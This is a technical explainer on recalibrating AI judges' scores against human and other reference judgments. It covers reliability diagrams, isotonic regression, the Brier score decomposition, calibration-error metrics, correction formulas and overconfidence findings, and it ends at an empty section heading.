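# Recalibrating AI judges after the fact against human and other outside judgments

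## AI judges, reference judgments and what recalibration changes

An AI judge is a language model or reward model that assigns a score or verdict to another system's output. Companies and researchers use AI judges to grade chatbot answers, worked solutions, code and summaries because they are faster and cheaper than human graders. A judge often ranks better answers above worse ones but scores them too high or too low. For example, it may give 4 out of 10 to an answer that a person would give an 8. Post-hoc recalibration is a statistical correction for this error that leaves the judge unchanged. It compares the judge's scores with a smaller set of outside judgments and fits a function, called the recalibration map, that converts each raw score into a corrected one.

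A judge can be a general language model that receives grading instructions along with the answer. A sample instruction in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks the model to rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and to write out its reasoning before the number. A judge can also be a reward model, which has learned a scoring function from examples in which people preferred one answer to another. Reward models usually give no explanation. *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out that a reward model's criteria come from its training data, while a prompted judge's come from its instructions. Either kind can also compare two answers and pick a winner, but a comparison doesn't show whether the winner is good enough. Rubric-based grading and educational feedback need absolute scores, as does reward modelling, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026).

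In 2023 Zheng and colleagues found that strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews later work that qualifies this result. Judges favour their own output, their comparisons shift with the order of the answers, and their agreement with people varies with the task and the raters' expertise.

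A reference judgment is the outside assessment used as the standard. It may be a human rating, an expert panel's score, the result of running a program against its tests, or a later outcome. The calibration set is the outputs that have both a judge's score and a reference judgment. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), for example, a subject-matter expert and a judge independently scored the same 100 responses from 0 to 5. The judge matched the expert's score in 55% of cases and came within one point in about 92%. Whether that is close enough depends on what the score is for. A one-point error does little harm in a rough survey of quality, but it does much more if 4 is the pass mark.

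Pass marks like this are common. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes a gate that lets an AI agent act on an answer if its score passes a threshold and otherwise sends the answer to a human reviewer. Without a gate, either the system acts on every answer, including the wrong ones, or people review every answer and their speed limits the whole system. A gate needs scores that are meaningful in absolute terms, because someone has to choose the threshold and know what effect it will have.

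### Calibration and ranking ability

Write S for the judge's raw score of an output, Y for the reference judgment of the same output, and f for the recalibration map. The corrected score f(S) is calibrated if

E[Y | f(S)] = f(S).

Among outputs with corrected score q, the average reference judgment is q. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then 80% of the answers with a corrected score of 0.8 are correct. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, describe a forecast with this property as one that people can take at face value. If the gate accepts only answers with a corrected score of at least 0.9, then on average at least 90% of the accepted answers are correct.

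The map f(s) = E[Y | S = s], the average reference judgment among outputs with raw score s, always satisfies the equation. Outputs that share a corrected score q all come from raw scores whose average reference judgment is q, so their pooled average is also q. The practical difficulty is estimating f from a limited calibration set.

Ranking ability is separate from calibration. It is how well the judge puts better outputs above worse ones, whatever numbers it uses. A score that gives every answer the overall average is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank anything. Alves and Vermeersch found something close to this when they asked a small language model to state its confidence in its own answers. The stated confidence differed from the actual accuracy by only about 7 percentage points on average, but it took just 8 distinct values across 10,705 answers and separated right answers from wrong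 ones hardly better than chance. A scorer they trained on the model's internal state was off by 22 points but separated right from wrong better than any other method they tried. Recalibration can make use of that ability, which the stated confidence almost entirely lacks.

Some authors use "calibration" for a weaker aim. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) stretch and shift each judge's scores until their overall distribution resembles that of human scores. This puts judges on a shared scale, which is useful when different studies use different judges, but it does not guarantee the equation above. A judge that scored at random could match the human distribution after this adjustment, even though the answers it marked 9 would be no better on average than those it marked 3.

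### Right order, wrong level

In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) audited AI judges against the ratings of people with experience in the relevant occupations. In a small example from the paper, a worker with paralegal experience rates five AI-drafted case summaries on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means the summary is usable without edits. A judge rates the same five.

| Summary | Worker's rating | Judge's raw score | Corrected score (raw + 4) |
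|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| E | 9 | 5 | 9 |

The judge ranks the summaries perfectly, but at a threshold of 7 the worker accepts three and the judge accepts none. Adding 4 to each of the judge's scores removes the disagreement without changing the ranking.

There is little reason to expect an AI judge's 7 to match a person's 7. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers by the same criteria on thirteen number scales, then converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 100. Compared with a 0-to-5 scale, the other scales moved 14.2% of the scores by more than 10 points. On a set of open-ended chat prompts, a 0.3-to-0.7 scale lowered the average score from 97.4 to 88.3. The choice of scale alone could therefore push an answer across a fixed pass mark.

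The correction in the table did not change the order of the scores because the map was strictly increasing, so a higher raw score always receives a higher corrected score.

*Claim.* If f is strictly increasing, then f(s₁) > f(s₂) exactly when s₁ > s₂.

*Proof.* If s₁ > s₂, then f(s₁) > f(s₂) because f is strictly increasing. If s₁ ≤ s₂, then f(s₁) ≤ f(s₂) for the same reason. So no pair changes order and no new tie appears.

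Any statistic that depends only on order therefore has the same value before and after recalibration. Examples are rank correlation, the share of pairs in the right order, and the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) states this result for AUROC and concludes that good ranking is compatible with excellent or terrible calibration, so it is not evidence of either. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tested 17 correction methods on four judges and five datasets, and the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction.

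Recalibration does not always preserve the ranking of outputs. Isotonic regression, a popular method that fits the best curve that never decreases, can produce flat stretches where outputs with different scores become tied. In Afrin and Shihab's experiments, it lowered the average AUROC from 0.611 to 0.589. A map that also takes account of the answer's length, or a separate map for each task, can reorder outputs. If a judge gives its highest scores to a type of answer that people dislike, the true curve E[Y | S = s] bends downwards at the top, and an increasing map cannot fit it there.

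### Which uses of a score change

A strictly increasing correction keeps scores in the same order, so it doesn't help anyone who only needs a ranking. The highest-scoring of several drafts still scores highest, and a reviewer who always reads the lowest-scoring tenth will read the same tenth.

A fixed threshold is different, as the five summaries show. For a single judge and a single task, recalibrating amounts to moving the cut-off, since "corrected score at least 7" and "raw score at least 3" select the same summaries. Recalibration helps by showing where to put the cut-off, so a map that is wrong for the task can make decisions much worse. Afrin and Shihab accepted answers with a score of at least 0.5 and then applied a map fitted on other subject areas. The share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average loss per decision rose from 0.507 to 0.728, where declining to decide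 counts as a loss of 0.5.

Recalibration can also change reported levels. The claim "Sixty per cent of the answers are acceptable" depends on where scores lie relative to a standard, so ranking the answers correctly isn't enough to support it. Correct rankings within tasks aren't enough to support comparisons across tasks either. Lyu and Thompson point out that multiplying all the scores within a task by a positive number and adding a constant, with both chosen separately for each task, can give each task any average while preserving every ranking inside it. A judge could therefore rank the legal summaries perfectly and the engineering reports perfectly, and still be wrong about which kind of work the AI does better.

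Comparisons between AI systems usually rest on average scores, and recalibration can reverse the order of two averages even when the map from raw to recalibrated scores is strictly increasing. Suppose one system's two answers score 5 and 5 and another's score 1 and 8. The first system leads, 5 to 4.5. If answers with raw scores of 1, 5 and 8 deserve 2, 4 and 9 by the reference standard, the second system leads after recalibration, 5.5 to 4. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, add that the judge's error may differ from one policy to another (a policy being the model, with its prompt and settings, whose outputs the judge is scoring), which no single map can correct. If a judge overrates long answers and one policy writes at length, a map fitted on a terser policy will score the wordier one too high.

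### Rewriting the prompt or retraining the judge

A developer who distrusts a judge's scores can also change the judge. Clearer instructions or a better rubric may improve its ranking ability, which a strictly increasing map cannot do. Examples can also help. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares fitting a rescaling to human-rated items with showing the judge the same items in its prompt. With fewer than about 40 items, the estimated gain from rescaling was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the judge improved when the examples were in its prompt.

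The drawback of changing a judge is that its earlier validation no longer applies. *Dear Algo* (2026), which concerns search and recommendation, treats the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and threshold as one unit and ties any validation to that unit. After a developer rewrites the judge, the old reference judgments are still good, but the judge has to score the calibration set again and the developer has to fit a new calibration map.

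Fine-tuning adjusts the judge's internal weights to match human ratings, and it costs more than prompting. Subasic and colleagues note that it takes a new training run whenever the rubric, the subject area or the underlying model changes. In Lyu and Thompson's audit, no prompting or fine-tuning method consistently brought scores back to the workers' level. It is probably best to improve the judge first and then recalibrate its scores, because a map fitted before the improvements will be out of date.

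### The precedent in weather forecasting

Weather services have corrected the output of imperfect models in this way for more than fifty years. In the late 1960s the main physical model of the US National Weather Service produced output only every 12 hours and treated roughly the lowest 500 metres of air as a single layer, which left out much of what decides local weather. Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry, of the service's Techniques Development Laboratory, used statistics to relate past observations to the models' predictions, a method that became known as model output statistics (MOS). Its first operational product, rain probabilities for the eastern United States, appeared in February 1969, according to Dallavalle (2020), in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*. A nationwide version replaced the forecasters' own subjective product in January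 1972, and Glahn and Lowry published their defining paper that December. By 2012 the system used 9 million regression equations and issued 75 million forecasts a day, according to Antolik (2012), in *Model Output Statistics (MOS)*. Three conditions helped the method work. First, the service kept long archives of a model that changed slowly. Glahn had warned in 1968 that the method needed both, and NOAA's *What is MOS?* still lists the need for new equations and a new sample among the drawbacks of changing the model. Second, the reference values came from instruments. Third, a weather forecast does not change the weather, whereas a published economic forecast can change the economy it describes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces that objection to economic forecasting to the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1928.

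AI judges only partly share these advantages. Their underlying models and prompts change often, so old scores soon become outdated. Many of the reference judgments are people's opinions, and people disagree. Developers also use the judge's scores to select answers and train models, so the outputs, unlike the weather, can change in response to the measurement. Afrin and Shihab stress that calibration is a property of a judge on a particular distribution of cases, not of the judge alone. How much of the weather services' success carries over therefore depends on transport, meaning whether a recalibration map fitted under one set of conditions stays correct under another.

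## Reliability diagrams: measuring how far a judge's scores are off

A reliability diagram plots the average reference judgment against the judge's score. In the simplest case, the score is the judge's probability that an answer is correct, and the reference label is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The curve follows the diagonal if the judge is calibrated and runs below it if the judge scores answers too high, for example if only 60% of the answers scored 0.9 are correct. The curve estimates E[Y | S = s], the expected reference judgment Y for answers with score s, so it also shows the recalibration map that would correct the error.

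### Why the picture depends on the bins

When a judge uses only a few different scores, a reliability diagram can plot the share of correct answers at each score. Scores with many decimal places rarely repeat, so most points on that plot would represent a single answer, at 0 if it is wrong or 1 if it is right. The classical solution is to group nearby scores into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plot each bin's share of correct answers against its average score.

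The choice of bins can change how a reliability diagram looks. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted a season of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and the three diagrams looked drastically different.

The same thing can happen with only eight answers. Suppose a judge scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and their labels are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, with 1 meaning correct. If we use two bins that meet at 0.5, the result depends on which bin includes the answer scored 0.5. If the upper bin includes it, half the answers in each bin are correct, and the judge's scores seem unrelated to correctness. If the lower bin includes it, a third of the answers in the lower bin and three fifths of those in the upper bin are correct, so the curve rises as it should.

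### Replacing the bins with isotonic regression

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan's alternative, the CORP diagram, uses isotonic regression to choose the bins. The only assumption is that the average label never falls as the score rises. The name stands for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and PAV-based, where PAV is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which computes the curve:

1. Sort the answers by score, and treat answers with the same score as one group.
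2. Give each group its average label as a fitted value.
3. Wherever a group's fitted value is higher than the next group's, merge the two and give the merged group the average of all its labels.
4. Repeat until the fitted values never decrease.

Here is the algorithm on the eight answers.

| Judge's score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
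| Merge 0.4 with 0.5 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 0.6 to that group | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Merge 0.7 with 0.8 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The answer scored 0.4 is correct and the one scored 0.5 is wrong, so the algorithm merges them and gives both 1/2. That is higher than the 0 for the answer scored 0.6, so this answer joins the group and all three get 1/3. The answers scored 0.7 and 0.8 are also in the wrong order, so the algorithm gives each 1/2. The values in the last row never decrease, so the algorithm stops. A CORP diagram plots these values against the judge's scores and joins the points with straight lines.

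The fitted values average 0.5, the same as the labels. Landesberg and Narayan point out that the algorithm always preserves this average, because each merge replaces some labels with their mean.

The flat stretches of the CORP curve are its bins, and the data determine where they begin and end. No other non-decreasing curve has a smaller squared error on the same answers. This also holds for every proper scoring rule, meaning any penalty that a forecaster minimises on average by stating the true probability. In Dimitriadis and colleagues' simulations, the CORP curve was closer to the true curve than any of the binned alternatives at every sample size tested.

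The true curve in those simulations rose. Where a true curve falls, isotonic regression draws a flat line, so a long flat stretch at high scores is a good reason to read some of the answers that received those scores.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the label, so lower is better. The judge's raw scores for the eight answers have a Brier score of 0.219. The fitted values from the last row of the table have 0.146. A constant score of 0.5, which is the share of correct answers, has 0.250. These three numbers divide the judge's error into three parts:

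- Miscalibration is the raw score's error minus the fitted curve's: 0.219 − 0.146 = 0.073.
- Discrimination is the constant's error minus the fitted curve's: 0.250 − 0.146 = 0.104.
- Uncertainty is the constant's error: 0.250.

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

0.219 = 0.073 − 0.104 + 0.250

Miscalibration and discrimination can't be negative, because the PAV algorithm finds the non-decreasing curve with the smallest error, and the raw scores and the constant are both non-decreasing curves.

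*Claim.* A strictly increasing recalibration map can reduce only the miscalibration.

*Proof.* Uncertainty depends only on the labels, which recalibration doesn't change. The PAV algorithm uses the scores only to sort the answers, and a strictly increasing map keeps them in the same order. Recalibration therefore leaves the fitted values, and hence the discrimination, unchanged.

So no increasing map can bring the Brier score on these eight answers below 0.146. A lower score would require a judge that ranks the answers better, or a map that uses information besides the judge's score.

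The rain forecasts for Niamey show why the split is useful. The European weather centre's 52-member ensemble, a world-leading system, had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 that a constant forecast equal to the season's rain frequency would have scored. The ensemble's discrimination was 0.044, but its miscalibration was larger, at 0.066. A statistically corrected version had lower discrimination, at 0.030, but its miscalibration was only 0.018, which gave it a better total of 0.232. To compare many forecasters at once, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, plot each one's discrimination against its miscalibration. An AI judge that is high on both is a good candidate for recalibration.

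Papers on AI judges sometimes confuse calibration with discrimination. *PRECISE* (2026) describes a judge as well calibrated if relevant items score close to 1 and irrelevant ones close to 0, but this mostly describes discrimination. A judge that gave 0.8 to every correct answer and 0.4 to every wrong one would separate them perfectly and still be miscalibrated, since all the answers at 0.8 are correct and none at 0.4 are.

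### How much of the gap is chance

The fitted curve's Brier score of 0.146 is too optimistic because it is measured on the same labels used to fit the curve. A fairer test leaves out one answer, refits the curve to the other seven, predicts the missing label by interpolation, and repeats this for each answer. The Brier score is then 0.40, much worse than the judge's raw 0.219 and worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. When the answer scored 0.8 is left out, for instance, the refitted curve maps every score from 0.7 upwards to 1, but that answer was wrong. This example illustrates how the algorithm works, but eight answers are far too few to correct a judge.

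Even a perfectly calibrated judge has an uneven curve in a small sample. To show how uneven, Dimitriadis and colleagues add a consistency band to the diagram. They assume that each score is the true probability, draw random labels from those probabilities, and run the PAV algorithm on them. They repeat this many times, and the band covers the middle 90% of the fitted values at each score. If the real curve leaves the band, chance probably doesn't explain the deviation. They also offer a confidence band, which surrounds the fitted curve and is built from labels simulated using the fitted values instead of the scores.

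Both bands assume that the cases are independent or exchangeable, which is doubtful when a calibration set contains several answers to each question. Eight answers also can't prove much. If the judge's eight scores were calibrated, about five of the answers would be correct on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2, so four correct answers are little evidence that the judge is overconfident.

Most papers on AI judges summarise the diagram with a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between score and accuracy across the bins, weighted by their size:

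ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |s̄ₖ − ȳₖ|

Here nₖ of the n answers fall in bin k, s̄ₖ is their average score and ȳₖ is the share of them that are correct. The ECE, like the diagram, depends on the bins. With the two bins above, the ECE of the eight answers is 0.131 if the answer scored 0.5 goes in the lower bin and 0.231 if it goes in the upper one. With each answer in its own bin, it is 0.394. Splitting the Brier score without bins has the same problem. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that when all the scores are distinct, the classical split counts the whole Brier score as miscalibration, and that isotonic regression avoids this.

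ECE also overstates, on average, the error of a well-calibrated judge. It takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge gives 20 answers a score of 0.8. On average 16 are correct, but the number varies from sample to sample, and the average size of the gap between the score and the fraction correct is 0.07. With 2,000 answers it would be about 0.007. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 cases and 15 bins, and found that ECE was systematically large (*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, 2020).

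This bias can lead developers to choose the wrong correction. When Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers, it picked the same method as their best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers. A less biased measure, which uses as many equally filled bins as it can while the curve still rises, picked the same method for seven. In general, they recommend putting the same number of cases in each bin. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes fitting the curve on some of the data and measuring how much it improves the scores on the rest. A badly fitted curve can then lower the estimated error but not inflate it.

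ECE can also reward a judge that always states the average accuracy, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out. On the eight answers, always stating 0.5 would give a better ECE than the judge's but a worse Brier score, 0.250 compared with 0.219. It is better to report the Brier score and its three parts, with ECE as a supplement.

### Ratings instead of yes/no labels

Many reference judgments are ratings, such as a score from 1 to 9. Gneiting and Resin extend the CORP diagram to ratings. The PAV algorithm then averages ratings instead of labels, and the mean squared error replaces the Brier score and splits in the same way. Gneiting and Resin also divide the miscalibration into an overall bias, which adding a constant to every score would remove, and a remainder that depends on the score.

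In Lyu and Thompson's example of five case summaries, every score was 4 points below the worker's rating, so the mean squared error is 16. The scores ranked the summaries perfectly, so the fitted curve matches the worker's ratings exactly and has an error of 0. A constant rating of 7, the worker's average, has an error of 2. The split is therefore 16 = 16 − 2 + 2, and all of the miscalibration is overall bias.

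Consistency bands are harder to draw for ratings. A probability of 0.8 determines how often the label should be 1, but an average rating of 6 doesn't determine how widely the individual ratings vary. Gneiting and Resin resample the differences between ratings and scores, a method they admit is crude. It assumes that the size and direction of these differences don't depend on the score. This assumption is questionable near the ends of a rating scale, because an answer with a predicted rating of 9 out of 9 can receive a lower rating but not a higher one.

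### How overconfident AI judges are

In most published measurements, AI judges are overconfident. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. They measured confidence in several ways, including asking the judge for a number from 0 to 100 along with its verdict, and asking for the verdict ten times and counting the share of votes for the winner.

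| Judge | Correct verdicts | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, share of ten votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 points | 13.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 47.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 68.9 |

The accuracies are those for stated confidence. The stated confidence of models such as GPT-4o clustered between 90% and 100%, far above their accuracy. Voting didn't fix this overconfidence, since a judge that repeats the same mistake ten times gets a confidence of 100%. The worst rows need some caution, because guessing would be right about half the time and the paper doesn't explain how a judge could be right in only 20% of pairs.

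The problem also occurs outside hard reasoning questions. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open-weight models rate the relevance of search results from 0 to 3 and compared the ratings with those of trained human assessors. The models rated 45% to 67% of the passages higher than the assessors did, and 5% to 12% lower. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own verdicts did not help identify the mistakes. On one of the two datasets, Gemma's average confidence was 0.987 when it correctly called a passage relevant and 0.989 when it did so incorrectly.

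Stronger judges seem to do better. Afrin and Shihab asked 13 judges for the probability that an answer was correct, for 40 answers in each of eight subject areas. Always saying 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. The eight judges in their main group, all with 7 billion parameters or fewer, averaged 0.414, and four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged 0.299. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.232, the only result better than 0.25, though it was the only large model they tested.

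*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds a similar change between generations. On three benchmarks, asking the model to state its confidence gave better calibration than using its internal token probabilities. The leading proprietary models released after 2025 kept their accuracy when asked this way, while older ones lost some. The best models are also fairly well calibrated about their own answers. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the ECE was 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.067 for GPT-5, against 0.053 for a human tester. These results are encouraging, but rating confidence in one's own answer is a different task from judging someone else's.

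Measured calibration errors vary widely among reward models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 26.7% on RewardBench for an untuned Qwen-2.5-32B and 5.2% for a version trained to predict grades of quality. In *WildReward* (2026), the ECE was under 3%, but only after a recalibration map fitted on half of the test pairs had converted reward differences into probabilities.

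A judge's scores can also be too low. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of three language models graded diagnoses more strictly than a panel of medical experts, and isotonic curves fitted to 330 of the panel's scores raised all of the jury's scores. So a developer can't safely lower a new judge's scores on the assumption that it is overconfident.

The share of a judge's error that comes from miscalibration also varies. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) compares language models' ratings of texts with human ones. On a dataset on the emotional intensity of texts, DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.534 and a Brier score of 0.455. A simple recalibration curve fitted on 1,000 texts reduced them to 0.028 and 0.161. Most of the original error was therefore miscalibration, but some error remained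 even with the ECE close to zero.

A diagram that combines several tasks can hide errors that cancel out, as Afrin and Shihab warn. Suppose answers with a score of 0.7 are correct 50% of the time in mathematics and 90% of the time in reading comprehension. With equal numbers of answers from each task, 70% are correct overall, so the point falls on the diagonal. The judge looks calibrated at that score, although it is off by 20 percentage points on both tasks. A developer should draw a separate diagram for each task that has enough reference judgments.

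### What coarse scores do to the plot

Language models tend to give round numbers when asked for a number. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), six models could choose any whole number from 0 to 100, but each used only 15 to 28 different values, and a single value dominated. Ties are therefore common. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the tie rate was 24.8% for GPT-5.2 and 59.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.

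Such scores produce only a few points on a reliability diagram. If a judge gives 600 answers a score of 0.9 and 400 a score of 0.8, the diagram has two points. Both are precise because each is based on hundreds of answers. But there is no data between them, so the corrected value for a score of 0.85 would be a guess. Bins also can't hold equal numbers of answers unless they split answers with identical scores. In this situation, Dimitriadis and colleagues draw dots and add a bar chart of how often each score occurs, which makes the gaps visible.

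Coarse scores also limit what a gate can do. If 70% of the 600 answers at 0.9 are correct, recalibration changes their score to 0.7, but the gate must still accept all of them or none. Some scores may also be placeholders. Afrin and Shihab recorded a 0.5 whenever a judge's reply contained no readable number, which happened for 20.6% of Gemma-2's replies and 14.1% of Phi-3's. A developer who does the same should mark these answers separately, or the diagram will show a column at 0.5 that doesn't reflect the judge's confidence.

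A coarse scale can still be informative. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a judge and human annotators decided which of two stories was more similar to a third and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The judge chose 5 for most cases and never chose 1. When it chose 2 or 3, it agreed with the humans about as often as expected by chance. When it chose 5 and the annotators were also confident, it agreed with them about 95% to 97% of the time. Keeping only the verdicts rated 5 would make the results more reliable but, according to the paper, would probably also favour easier cases.

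## Fitting a curve from judge scores to reference scores

The curve in a reliability diagram estimates the correction a judge needs. But as the eight-answer example showed, a curve that follows a small calibration set too closely can do badly on new answers. Developers therefore often use a simpler formula with one, two or three numbers to fit, which needs fewer reference judgments but may have the wrong shape. They also have to decide whether to correct each judge score to the average human rating for answers with that score, or to make the corrected scores as a whole as spread out as human ratings.

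### The common formulas

In this table, s is the judge's score and p is a score between 0 and 1 that stands for a probability. The log-odds of p are logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability.

| Map | Formula | Numbers to fit | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear shift and stretch | a + b·s | 2 | Cannot bend, and can run past the ends of the scale |
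| Temperature scaling | σ(logit(p) / T) | 1 | Leaves 0.5 at 0.5, even if the judge is too strict there |
| Platt scaling | σ(A·s + B) | 2 | The true curve may not be S-shaped |
| Beta calibration | σ(a·log p + b·log(1 − p) + c) | 3 | Sensitive to scores very close to 0 or 1 |
| Isotonic regression | Any curve that never decreases | Up to one per distinct score | Overfits small calibration sets and creates ties |
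| Quantile matching | F_Y⁻¹(F_S(s)) | Up to one per distinct score | The result is not the average reference judgment |

Temperature scaling makes a judge more or less confident by moving its high and low scores symmetrically away from or toward 0.5. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25. This suits a judge whose only problem is overconfidence.

John Platt introduced Platt scaling in 1999 for a different problem, classifiers whose scores have no fixed range. Its main disadvantage, according to *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015), is that it fits an S-shaped curve when the best curve is quite often far from S-shaped. This matters most when the calibration set is large enough to learn the right shape.

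Platt scaling can also worsen the calibration of a judge that is already calibrated. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) discusses this criticism. No choice of A and B makes σ(A·p + B) equal to p for every p, because the log-odds of p are not a linear function of p. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, avoids this by using the log-odds as the input, which gives σ(a·logit(p) + b). This formula returns p unchanged when a = 1 and b = 0.

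Beta calibration adds a third number, so that the correction near 1 can differ from the correction near 0. This helps with a judge that is too sure of good answers but not of bad ones. The formula fails at exactly 0 or 1, where a logarithm is infinite, so Li first moves all probabilities into the range 0.001 to 0.999. For a judge that often states 100% confidence, the choice of limits affects the whole curve. Li also adds a penalty that pulls the three numbers towards the values that leave scores unchanged.

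Quantile matching works by rank. F_S(s) is the share of the judge's scores at or below s, and F_Y⁻¹ finds the human rating with the same share of human ratings at or below it. If 30% of the judge's scores are 2 or lower and 30% of human ratings are 3 or lower, a judge's 2 becomes a 3. The method uses only the two lists of scores, not which rating belongs to which answer.

### Average ratings or the spread of ratings

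The first five maps in the table are usually fitted by regression, which compares each judge score with the rating of the same answer. Least-squares regression estimates the average rating at each score. Quantile matching doesn't estimate this average, as an example with nine answers shows. In this example, the judge is one point too strict on average.

| Judge's score | Human ratings of the three answers | Average rating | Quantile matching |
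|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 3 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3, 5, 5 | 4.33 | 5 |

People gave three 1s, three 3s and three 5s, and quantile matching reproduces this distribution exactly. But the answers with a corrected score of 5 have an average human rating of only 4.33, so the corrected scores are not calibrated. The average ratings are calibrated, but their standard deviation is 1.09, compared with 1.63 for the human ratings.

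This narrowing isn't a mistake in the regression. The variance of the ratings has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | S]) + E[Var(Y | S)]

The variance of the ratings is the variance of the average rating at each judge score plus the average variance among answers with the same judge score. The second part is positive unless the judge's score completely determines the rating, so the corrected scores, which are those average ratings, are less spread out than the ratings themselves.

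Restoring the full spread has a cost in accuracy.

If the corrected scores have the same mean and the same variance v as the ratings, and their correlation with the ratings is r, their mean squared error is 2v(1 − r). When r is below 0.5, this error is larger than the error from giving every answer the average rating.

*Proof.* When two quantities have equal means, their mean squared difference is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, which here is v + v − 2rv = 2v(1 − r). Giving every answer the average rating has a mean squared error of v, which is smaller than 2v(1 − r) when r < 0.5.

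A linear regression has an error of v(1 − r²), which is never larger than v. In the example, v is 2.67 and r is 0.67, so the error is 1.48 for regression and 1.78 for quantile matching, compared with 2.56 for the raw scores.

The ranking reverses if we measure the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between score and rating, which is 1.04 for regression and 0.89 for quantile matching. Predicting the median minimizes this error, and the median ratings in the three rows happen to be 1, 3 and 5. A comparison that reports only absolute errors therefore can't show which method estimates the average rating better.

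Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, correctly objects that quantile matching ignores the pairing of scores and ratings. Morandi adds that it could therefore give a high-scoring answer a low corrected score, but this is wrong because quantile matching never maps a higher judge score to a lower corrected score.

Weather and climate researchers have argued over the same choice. They call the method quantile mapping and routinely use it to correct rainfall in climate simulations. A climate simulation is meant to reproduce the statistics of the weather, not the weather on a given day, so simulated and observed days can't be paired for a regression. Maraun (2013), in *Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling*, found that the method can work when the observations are about as detailed as the model, but that it exaggerates extremes over larger areas and distorts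 trends when it is used to turn coarse model output into local rainfall.

The case against quantile mapping is stronger for forecasts, which are paired with observations. Zhao, Bennett and colleagues (2017) tested it on seasonal rainfall forecasts in *How Suitable Is Quantile Mapping for Postprocessing GCM Precipitation Forecasts?* It removed the overall bias very well. But where the raw forecasts had little correlation with the observed rainfall, the corrected forecasts tended to be worse than predictions from the historical record alone, as expected from the claim above. AI judge scores are paired in the same way, because a calibration set matches each score with a rating of the same answer.

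Regression is therefore the better choice for a gate or any other use that depends on what a single answer's score means. Quantile matching is better for describing how ratings are distributed across a collection of answers.

### Seventeen methods on the same data

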